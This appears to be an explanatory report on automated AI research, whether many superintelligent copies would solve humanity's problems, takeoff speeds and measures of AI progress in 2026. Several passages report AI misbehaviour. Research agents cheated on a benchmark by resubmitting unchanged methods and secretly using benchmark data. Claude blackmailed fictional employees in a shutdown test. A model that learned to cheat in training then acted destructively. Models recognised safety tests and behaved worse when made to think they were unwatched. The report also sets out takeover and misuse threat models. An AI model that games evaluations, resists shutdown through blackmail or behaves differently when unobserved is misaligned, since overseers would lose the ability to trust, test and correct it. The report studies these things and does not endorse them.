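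A larger project followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read what the others had tried, propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model, and the result went on a shared leaderboard. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

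For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, a selection that favours lucky scores. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a laboratory could afford many attempts.

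The two projects disagree somewhat about variety. Chen and colleagues found that agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not get better results, and that starting from a human idea did not help either. The earlier project instead tested whether to spread the copies out at the start. Spreading them out probably matters more when a problem has many promising approaches and the copies would otherwise all choose the same one.

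### Separable work and automatic checks

All these projects could be divided into parts that agents could do without much discussion, such as separate faults, lines of proof or training methods. The agents therefore had little of the coordination overhead that ruined the Minecraft teams. When there were no more separate parts to work on, as happened with the Linux kernel, the extra agents were useless until a person found a new way to divide the task.

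Each team also had an external check on its work, such as whether a compiler built a working kernel, whether Lean accepted a proof, or what score a result got on a benchmark. Such checks catch many errors that the agents share, and they make a written record of the results worth keeping. A new copy of an agent can trust the verified results in that record without repeating the work, so the team can make progress for weeks even though no agent remembers more than its own session.

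But a check is useful only if it measures what people want. Wen and colleagues found that their agents could do well on the mathematics problems without using the weaker model's supervision, by noticing that the most frequent answer was usually right, so they kept those problems out of the main contest. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others secretly used data from the benchmark. In both projects, people chose the problem and designed the measure of success, and Wen and colleagues expect designing such measures to become the main bottleneck.

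### Judging ideas

When there is no automatic check, a team has to rely on its own reviewers. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes one attempt in which an agent wrongly claimed that it had solved an open problem and that a known mathematical limit could be improved. The system recorded rejections from three reviewers, each a different company's model, but only two had found fault with the argument. The third had failed to run because of a technical error, which the system counted as a rejection. The verdict was right, but it looked better supported than it was, and the same error would have caused the system to reject a sound proof.

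*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated AI safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. Researchers would have to combine many results into one estimate of the risk, and they might not notice mistakes on questions where human judgment is unreliable. The faults that Chen and colleagues studied are easier to notice because benchmarks for them already exist.

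Choosing which research to do is another task that can't be checked automatically. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

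The experts' preferences may be wrong, since nobody carried out all the proposals to see which succeeded. The result also seems to conflict with Anthropic's comparison from April, in which its model usually made better research decisions than people. The two may be compatible, because an agent choosing the next step in a project can learn from the results so far, which nobody has when judging a proposal before work begins. A laboratory deciding how to use a million copies would have to make many of its choices without such results.

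## Would many superintelligent minds solve humanity's problems?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues in detail that superintelligent minds would solve many of humanity's problems. He predicts that what he calls a "country of geniuses" would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in its first five to ten years. That might bring reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more, and cure most mental illness. Human lifespan might double to about 150 years, though nobody could confirm that within the decade.

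### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it runs out of planes. Economists would say the marginal returns to pilots are then low. Amodei applies the same idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task requires, and he lists five things that can limit how much intelligence helps.

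| Limit | Example | How intelligence might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories of particles but too few accelerator results to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
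| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another | Hardly at all, in general |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for drug trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Better trial systems, or places with simpler rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Chaos is an especially hard limit to overcome. If errors grow tenfold every day, measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only six days.

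Amodei expects the limits to slow the geniuses severely at first, but less as they find ways around them. He also thinks powerful AI will probably help build even more capable AI, but this will matter less than people imagine because other things will be in short supply. His forecast therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

He is most optimistic about biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, for several reasons. The same few people often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years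 to turn it into a general editing tool. Many successful projects were cheap and began as afterthoughts. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

These are reasonable clues, but they don't measure the returns to intelligence. Successful scientists also attract money and good colleagues, which could explain why the same names recur. Missing data may help explain the delay over CRISPR, which in hindsight looks like a failure of imagination. Biologists in the 1980s had sequenced very few genomes, and comparing genomes later helped to show what CRISPR did. By Amdahl's law, a single line of research can go ten times faster only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of its current duration. Amodei relies on parallel work to avoid this problem. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical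 of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

### Kelly's objection

The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading existing research, because nobody has yet collected the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations might run very fast, but scientists would still have to test them against real cells, which would not grow any faster. Kelly (2017) later listed the claim that superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions that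 he said had no evidence behind them.

Amodei answers a view similar to Kelly's, though he doesn't mention Kelly. On this view, shortages of data and slow-moving societies would leave better-than-human intelligence with little to add. Amodei replies that AI would do the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments, controlling laboratory robots and telling human staff what to run, so it would produce new data as well as analyse existing data.

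This answers Kelly's complaint about pure thought but not his point about time, which Amodei largely accepts. They agree on more than their tone suggests. Kelly allows that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and Amodei denies that it would transform the world in days. Both use particle physics as an example. They disagree about whether what mostly slows science is the wait for results or a lack of good ideas. Kelly suspects that thinking is only a small part of science, whereas Amodei believes that ideas are often what is missing.

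The protein-folding program AlphaFold partly supports both Kelly and Amodei. Kelly quoted, as an example of thinkism, a scenario where an AI solves a protein-folding problem within hours. AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins very quickly, and Amodei cites it as proof that AI can succeed where decades of human modelling had struggled. But it learned from a large collection of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

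### Answers that a computer can check

Progress has been fastest in fields where researchers don't have to wait for experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes rapid advances in theoretical computer science partly to Lean, which made results much easier to check. The paper predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up before others.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. In August 2026, Claude tried to prove it and failed. None of the 650 ideas from the first session worked, but a failed idea in mathematics uses only computing time. Anthropic announced a smaller, related result that Claude had found as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved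 than it was a week ago". On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it.

Williams reports that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm all 17 million lines of the proof by the next day. They were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Automatic checking can therefore save even more time than automatic discovery. A person still played an important part in the AI-assisted proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

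Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand why. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians had valued the problem partly for the new ideas they thought a proof would need, and they can't yet tell whether this proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) had already noted in September that mathematicians were using Lean to claim theorems before writing them up in an understandable way.

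Next, on 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample by an internal Claude model to settle the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space moves most points but keeps every point on its axis within that axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved linear operation on Hilbert space, a kind of space with infinitely many dimensions, similarly keeps some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero point, within itself. The counterexample shows that the answer is no.

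*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how auditors rebuilt the proof in isolation and ran it through three checkers. They also confirmed that the formal statement concerned Hilbert spaces rather than Banach spaces in general, for which counterexamples were already known. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to check that it is the statement people care about.

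A famous conjecture can be written as a formal statement and a computer can check its proof, but it is hard to imagine doing this for most of the problems in the hivemind picture. Nobody can write "end malaria" as a formal statement and have a computer confirm that a plan achieves it. Williams also raises the possibility that the ability behind these proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

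### Answers that need trials

Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI, shows how long development can take after a promising idea. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

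金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) describes a Phase III trial of rentosertib, a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The researchers plan to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing who receives which. They will mainly measure how fast patients lose the ability to breathe out forcefully. A million geniuses could analyse the results in seconds, but they would still have to follow each patient for a year to get them.

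Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. An average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need many patients to distinguish the benefit from chance. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. Statistics partly support his argument. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug twice as effective needs about a quarter as many, or 80 instead of 320, and recruiting them takes less time.

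A stronger effect doesn't make rare side effects easier to find, though. If a drug seriously harms one patient in a thousand, a trial that gave it to all 320 patients would have only about a 27% chance of including even one case. Amodei acknowledges that a treatment for ageing might need decades of follow-up unless researchers first found a reliable early sign that it worked.

The length of each trial matters most when each has to build on the last. Amodei assumes about a year for each drug, which would allow five to ten rounds of learning in his five to ten years. If each round took three or four years instead, there would be only one to three. Researchers could still test hundreds of drugs at once, but they would have few chances to learn from mistakes in human trials. AI may shorten some of the delays. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, for example, suggests that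 AI could speed up recruitment by searching health records for suitable patients.

The same paper predicts that AI will speed up some sciences more than others, depending on how much researchers can reduce the testing bottleneck. Kelly's argument leads to a similar conclusion, since ideas would become easy to produce while experiments stayed slow. But a growing backlog of untested hypotheses wouldn't necessarily mean slower discovery. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year would benefit from having a thousand hypotheses instead of a hundred if it could tell which ten were best.

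That depends heavily on judging ideas before anyone tests them, and the best model barely did better than guessing when Baig, Joren and Benton tested this for AI safety proposals. Biology may be different, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on a large scale. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had produced from puzzles in the scientists' own work. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, in fields from chemistry and biology to medicine and the social sciences. They write that claims about AI accelerating discovery have outpaced the evidence from working scientists.

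### Poverty, consent and conflicting aims

Amodei is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease, because an economy depends on many people's decisions, and corruption and weak institutions can make a good plan fail. He still thinks greater intelligence could much improve some of the decisions involved. People eradicated smallpox through well-planned campaigns, and several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year for long periods after their governments chose good policies. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

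In what Amodei calls a "dream scenario", developing economies would grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per person in five to ten years. He puts average income in the region at about $2,000. Growing at 20% a year, that would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so catching up with China would take roughly ten years. It would take longer if the 20% referred to the total economy and the population kept growing.

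Some technical solutions bypass weak institutions but create a problem of consent. Amodei suggests that gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population, could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry a disease. This would take one or a few central actions instead of treatment for millions of people. But people living in the region couldn't refuse a gene drive the way they can refuse a vaccine. Better science could reduce the ecological risk, but it wouldn't settle whether one country may release mosquitoes that will fly into another. Amodei doesn't think it is ethical to force people to accept the benefits of AI, and he expects most of those who resist to accept them eventually.

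In other cases, people agree on the facts and still want different things. Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a school or a flood wall, and its voters fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clinic | School | Flood wall |
| B | School | Flood wall | Clinic |
| C | Flood wall | Clinic | School |

If two-thirds of a town's voters prefer a clinic to a school, two-thirds prefer the school to a flood wall, and two-thirds prefer the flood wall to the clinic, then whatever the town builds, a majority would have preferred something else. A superintelligent adviser could predict exactly what each project would do, but if the voters had already taken those effects into account, the predictions wouldn't change their preferences. The adviser might find a way to build two of the projects for the price of one, which would help a great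 deal. It might also find a compromise, and Amodei hopes that AI will help citizens find common ground. But someone would still have to decide what counts as a fair compromise.

Intelligence helps least when people are trying to defeat one another. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy as he expects it to favour health, because both sides in a conflict can use it. He also worries that it will improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats.

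### Whose goals would the copies serve?

Even copies that work together perfectly need goals, and several parties could set them. Developers shape a model's aims during training. Anthropic, for example, uses a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the values and character it wants Claude to have. Customers give instructions to the copies they rent, and a government might take control of all the copies. The copies might also acquire aims that nobody intended, because training is imprecise.

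Shared aims, mutual trust and quick communication would help copies cooperate just as much if their aims were bad for people. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, models seemed to cooperate with similar partners only for their own gain. Shulman pointed out that an army of loyal copies could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, but he didn't specify who should control it.

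In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei treats the same country of geniuses as a possible threat to national security. He imagines it taking ten mental steps for every one that other countries take, and lists five dangers:

1. The country's own aims might be hostile.
2. The geniuses might follow orders like mercenaries, and terrorists might hire some of them.
3. A dictator or a company might control the country and use it to seize power.
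4. The country might be peaceful but cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
5. The new technology might change the world so fast that societies became unstable.

Only the first case requires the copies to disobey. In most of the others, they could do exactly what someone asked, so making them obedient would not be enough. Amodei is most worried about biological weapons. Today, someone with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while an angry loner usually lacks the skill, which a copy could supply. A company can't easily avoid this by leaving biology out of the training, because much of the same knowledge would help cure disease.

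Amodei rejects both the view that machines trained to follow instructions could never turn against people and the view that training will inevitably make them seek power. He finds the second view too confident, because AI systems have repeatedly surprised the people who build them. He cites Anthropic's experiments as evidence against the first. When Claude learned in a test that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible, and models from other major developers often did the same. In another experiment, Claude learned to cheat during training although its instructions forbade it, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved that problem by telling the model that it was allowed to cheat.

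Critics call such experiments artificial. That criticism fits the blackmail experiment, which used an invented situation, better than the cheating experiment, which used real training environments. Developers also cannot rely on tests before release to find every fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of these tests as tests, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe that nobody was testing it.

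People often keep one another in check because they differ. Amodei doubts that good AI systems would restrain bad ones in this way, because companies use similar training methods, which may share the same flaws. A hivemind of exact copies would have even less protection, because its members would also share the same weights. A situation that led one copy to betray people would probably lead any other copy that met it to do the same. Copies with different instructions or information might behave differently, but the closer they came to acting as one mind, the fewer of them would be likely to object.

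An AI's goals also affect how quickly the benefits could arrive. Amodei counts laws and consent among the limits on intelligence because he assumes that the geniuses would respect them. An AI that didn't could skip the 52-week trial and release the gene drive without asking anyone. It might get some results sooner while harming patients and overriding the people it was supposed to help. His prediction of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years therefore applies to AI that already has acceptable aims.

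Amodei believes the odds of overcoming these dangers are good if people act decisively and carefully. He wants developers to train models to have a stable character, examine their internal workings, monitor them in use and publish the faults they find. He also wants laws that require this kind of openness, since competition discourages caution. He worries most about the least responsible companies, which he notes also oppose regulation most strongly.

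## Would the transition be sudden?

People who call the arrival of superintelligence "sudden" may mean any of three things. AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in very little time. Progress might jump ahead of its earlier trend, with gains that would otherwise have taken decades coming all at once. Or the change might surprise most people, even if it happened smoothly.

Rapid growth, a jump off the trend, and surprise can each happen without the other two. A quantity on a hyperbolic curve that goes to infinity at year 20 grows tenfold between years 19 and 19.9, but it stays on the curve, and anyone who had worked out the formula would expect the growth. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span nearly twice the previous record. That was a jump off the trend, but engineers had been building the bridge publicly for four years, and record spans did not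 keep doubling afterwards.

The transition could surprise people even without fast progress or a sudden jump in ability. Suppose the length of task that an agent completes half the time doubles every 3.6 months. Someone tries an agent with a ten-hour horizon on a 160-hour project, finds it useless and stops paying attention. A little over fourteen months later, after four doublings, agents succeed at such projects half the time, though the rate of progress has not changed.

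### One machine or a whole economy

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated these questions on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" increase in capability, one that would take weeks or hours and leave a single AI far ahead of everything else, including other AI projects.

His main reason was recursion. An AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements, whereas people have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years with much the same brains. He also pointed to evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and no new kind of natural selection produced them, yet humans can do vastly more. A few more insights of the right sort might have a similar effect on a machine.

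Hanson also thought that growth could become much faster. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another change of the same proportions would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But he expected many firms and countries to share in this growth, because most innovation consists of many small improvements that firms buy, copy and leak. Farming and industry both gave early adopters an advantage, but no small group took over the world in either case.

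So far Hanson looks right about sharing. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, compares the leading laboratories' best models over time. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and led for a while, then Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and caught up. That lead was nothing like the one Yudkowsky described, but his argument was about a stage when AI does most of the research, which no laboratory has reached. If a company is six months ahead of its rivals when progress becomes ten times faster, then six months later it is ahead by what used to be five years of work.

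### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed settling part of the argument by looking at the economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

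Christiano expected a slow transition because a slightly worse version of any powerful AI should come first, and people would already be using it. On this view, AI that can double the economy in four years comes before AI that can double it in one. He didn't accept the argument that AI could leap ahead as humans did over chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could appear as a by-product and then make a great difference. AI developers aim for usefulness at every stage, so they should find most of the easy gains along the way.

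The test measures smoothness more than duration. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. In the example that ends at year 20, the four-year doubling runs from year 12 to year 16 and the one-year doubling from year 18 to year 19. This counts as a slow takeoff, but governments would have only two years between the two doublings.

It also assumes that capable AI quickly raises economic output. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people could lose control of events before any large rise in growth. Christiano's slightly worse AI might exist for only a few months before its successor, and few industries can reorganise in that time.

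### The horsepower explosion

Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, founders of the automation company Mechanize, expect explosive economic growth but think "intelligence explosion" is a poor name for it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines did provide far more physical power, but it would have achieved much less if farming, transport, law and finance had not also been changing and people had not been moving to cities.

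They also thought that AI was missing several major abilities. Besiroglu counted roughly one big advance every three years over the previous decade, first game-playing, then language, then reasoning. Each had required about a thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought training compute could grow only another 1,000 to 10,000 times before data centres and power stations consumed a sizeable share of world output. Working coherently over long periods might need a separate advance, as might handling images, sound and text the way people do. Erdil added that jobs are more complicated than they look from outside. Travel agents, for example, spend little of their day booking flights.

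Part of this has turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu suggested that people might look back in three to five years and see what had unlocked agency, but within two years agents were completing software tasks about a working week long. He had asked for more than software, though. For example, an AI that could download an unfamiliar new video game and play it to the end would have changed his mind substantially.

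The comparison with horsepower fits the economy better than it fits research. Unlike a steam engine, AI might help reform contract law and design better versions of itself. The complementary changes could therefore come faster than they did in the nineteenth century, though those that need buildings, machinery or new laws would still take time.

### Software, chips and factories

How fast a feedback loop runs depends on what AI has to improve. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought distinguishes three loops:

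| Loop | What AI improves | Delay before the gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Weeks or months, to train a new model |
| Chip technology | The design of chips | Months or more, to put a new design into production |
| Chip production | The number of chips, and the factories and machines that make them | Years, to build factories |

The software loop could run by itself inside one company. If it did, capability might rise steeply while the outside world looked much the same, with no new construction. The transition would be short and would surprise most people. It might also give one company or government a long lead, as Yudkowsky feared.

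With all three loops running, the explosion would involve mines, power stations, robots and chip factories in many countries. It would start more slowly than one driven by the software loop alone, and it would be visible from satellites. It could also last longer, because the software loop has to stop when algorithms approach the best that a fixed stock of chips allows.

The feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production may also run one after another. If returns to software research are too low, or experiments need too much compute, software improvements alone would not lead to runaway progress. AI could still design better chips and later help build more of them, so the transition might begin gradually and speed up once machines could do physical work.

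### How often technologies jump

Some predictions of a sudden transition assume that technology often improves in large jumps. To test this, the research group AI Impacts collected long-run data for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020) on measures such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented.

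AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that each produced a jump worth more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, plus 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a 1987 material that conducted electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than earlier ones. About a third of the trends contained a large jump, but AI Impacts had deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. Even so, the average trend had only about one large jump per thousand years of data.

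A technology can also jump ahead on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram. The evidence on explosive power per dollar is weaker, and it showed no clear progress.

Large jumps in technological progress are rare, but too common to rule out. They are a doubtful guide to AI. Several came from a decision to build something much bigger, such as a bridge, and a company can make a similar decision about a training run. But none came from a technology improving itself. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require a jump, because a feedback loop can make progress very fast but still smooth.

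### The pace of AI in 2026

AI progress has sped up since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the doubling time is about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the shape of the speed-up. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to early data on four measures of capability. They then checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated. For those three, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.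 The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. The other three measures draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may apply to fewer kinds of tasks than it appears to.

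The shape of the trend matters because a feedback loop should make progress speed up repeatedly. Two straight lines suggest a single improvement in method, followed by steady progress at a higher rate. But several upward-bending curves, including ones for explosive growth, fit individual measures nearly as well as the two lines did, so the data available in April could not rule out a loop.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence for a sudden transition. METR found that the pace of progress had doubled, though the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

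Nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic each appear to have sped up once, by a factor of about two, at different times. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to AI agents doing research, because agents were not yet good enough to help much. Large-scale reasoning training seemed to explain it, and Anthropic might have made the same change a year later. This explanation fits the public scores well, but it doesn't account for the unpublished evidence that persuaded METR's staff.

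Estimates from outside the companies had been lower. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the acceleration is hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. People who follow AI for a living can evidently be surprised by a change of pace that has been under way for months.

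In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concluded that AI had automated some parts of Google DeepMind's research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model did score above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

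At the end of November, DeepMind's chief executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) presents this as the reason DeepMind recovered after the analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August that it was no longer a frontier laboratory. Kavukcuoglu's remark and the safety report can both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs ever more research to keep up the same pace, and AI might supply a large part of it. AI would then be a major cause of progress without speeding it up. But the remark, made in an interview, is weaker evidence than the safety report, which rests on an assessment of the company's research.

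### What pretraining loss measures

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If the probability was 0.2, this word adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, to the total. If it was 0.4, the word adds only 0.92. The loss is the average over every token in the test:

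L = −(1/n)(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss L is also called log-perplexity, and e^L is called perplexity. Pachocki treats prediction as a form of compression, since a program that can guess most of a text needs to store very little of it. He regards progress in compression as the key to understanding progress in AI.

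OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year and was now rising by about 17% a year.

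The exact factor depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. It also reports no matching break in two broad indexes of capability, Epoch AI's and METR's own. If models had improved at everything seven times as fast, those indexes should have turned sharply upwards.

A model can become much more useful while its loss barely changes, partly because loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a program are easy to guess, but whether the program works may depend on one token in a thousand. A model that raised its probability of getting that token right from 50% to 99% would lower its loss by only about 0.0007.

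The loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became far more useful in those years, so the loss reflected almost none of the progress.

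According to Techkoll, METR's staff hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when they reason at length. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat. In their account, OpenAI may have relied on such gains until 2025 and then returned to improving pretraining, which would cause a sharp bend in the loss but not in the indexes.

The measurement may also be unreliable. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the change could raise the loss of a model that was no worse. Mowshowitz adds that the test set was small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

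Even if the bend is real, it may have a more ordinary cause than AI doing research. gw (2026) proposes one in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixed an old problem, applied two years of accumulated ideas and had plenty of unused compute would produce the same kind of bend. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation that any alternative must improve on.

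Anthropic's figures give some support to both sides. Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports METR's reading that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never stopped falling. If gw's explanation is right, we would expect a milder bend at a company with no long stall. But the fact that the curve bends at all suggests a more general cause, which could be AI research assistants, more compute or both. The companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the slopes directly.

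### Institutions and weak links

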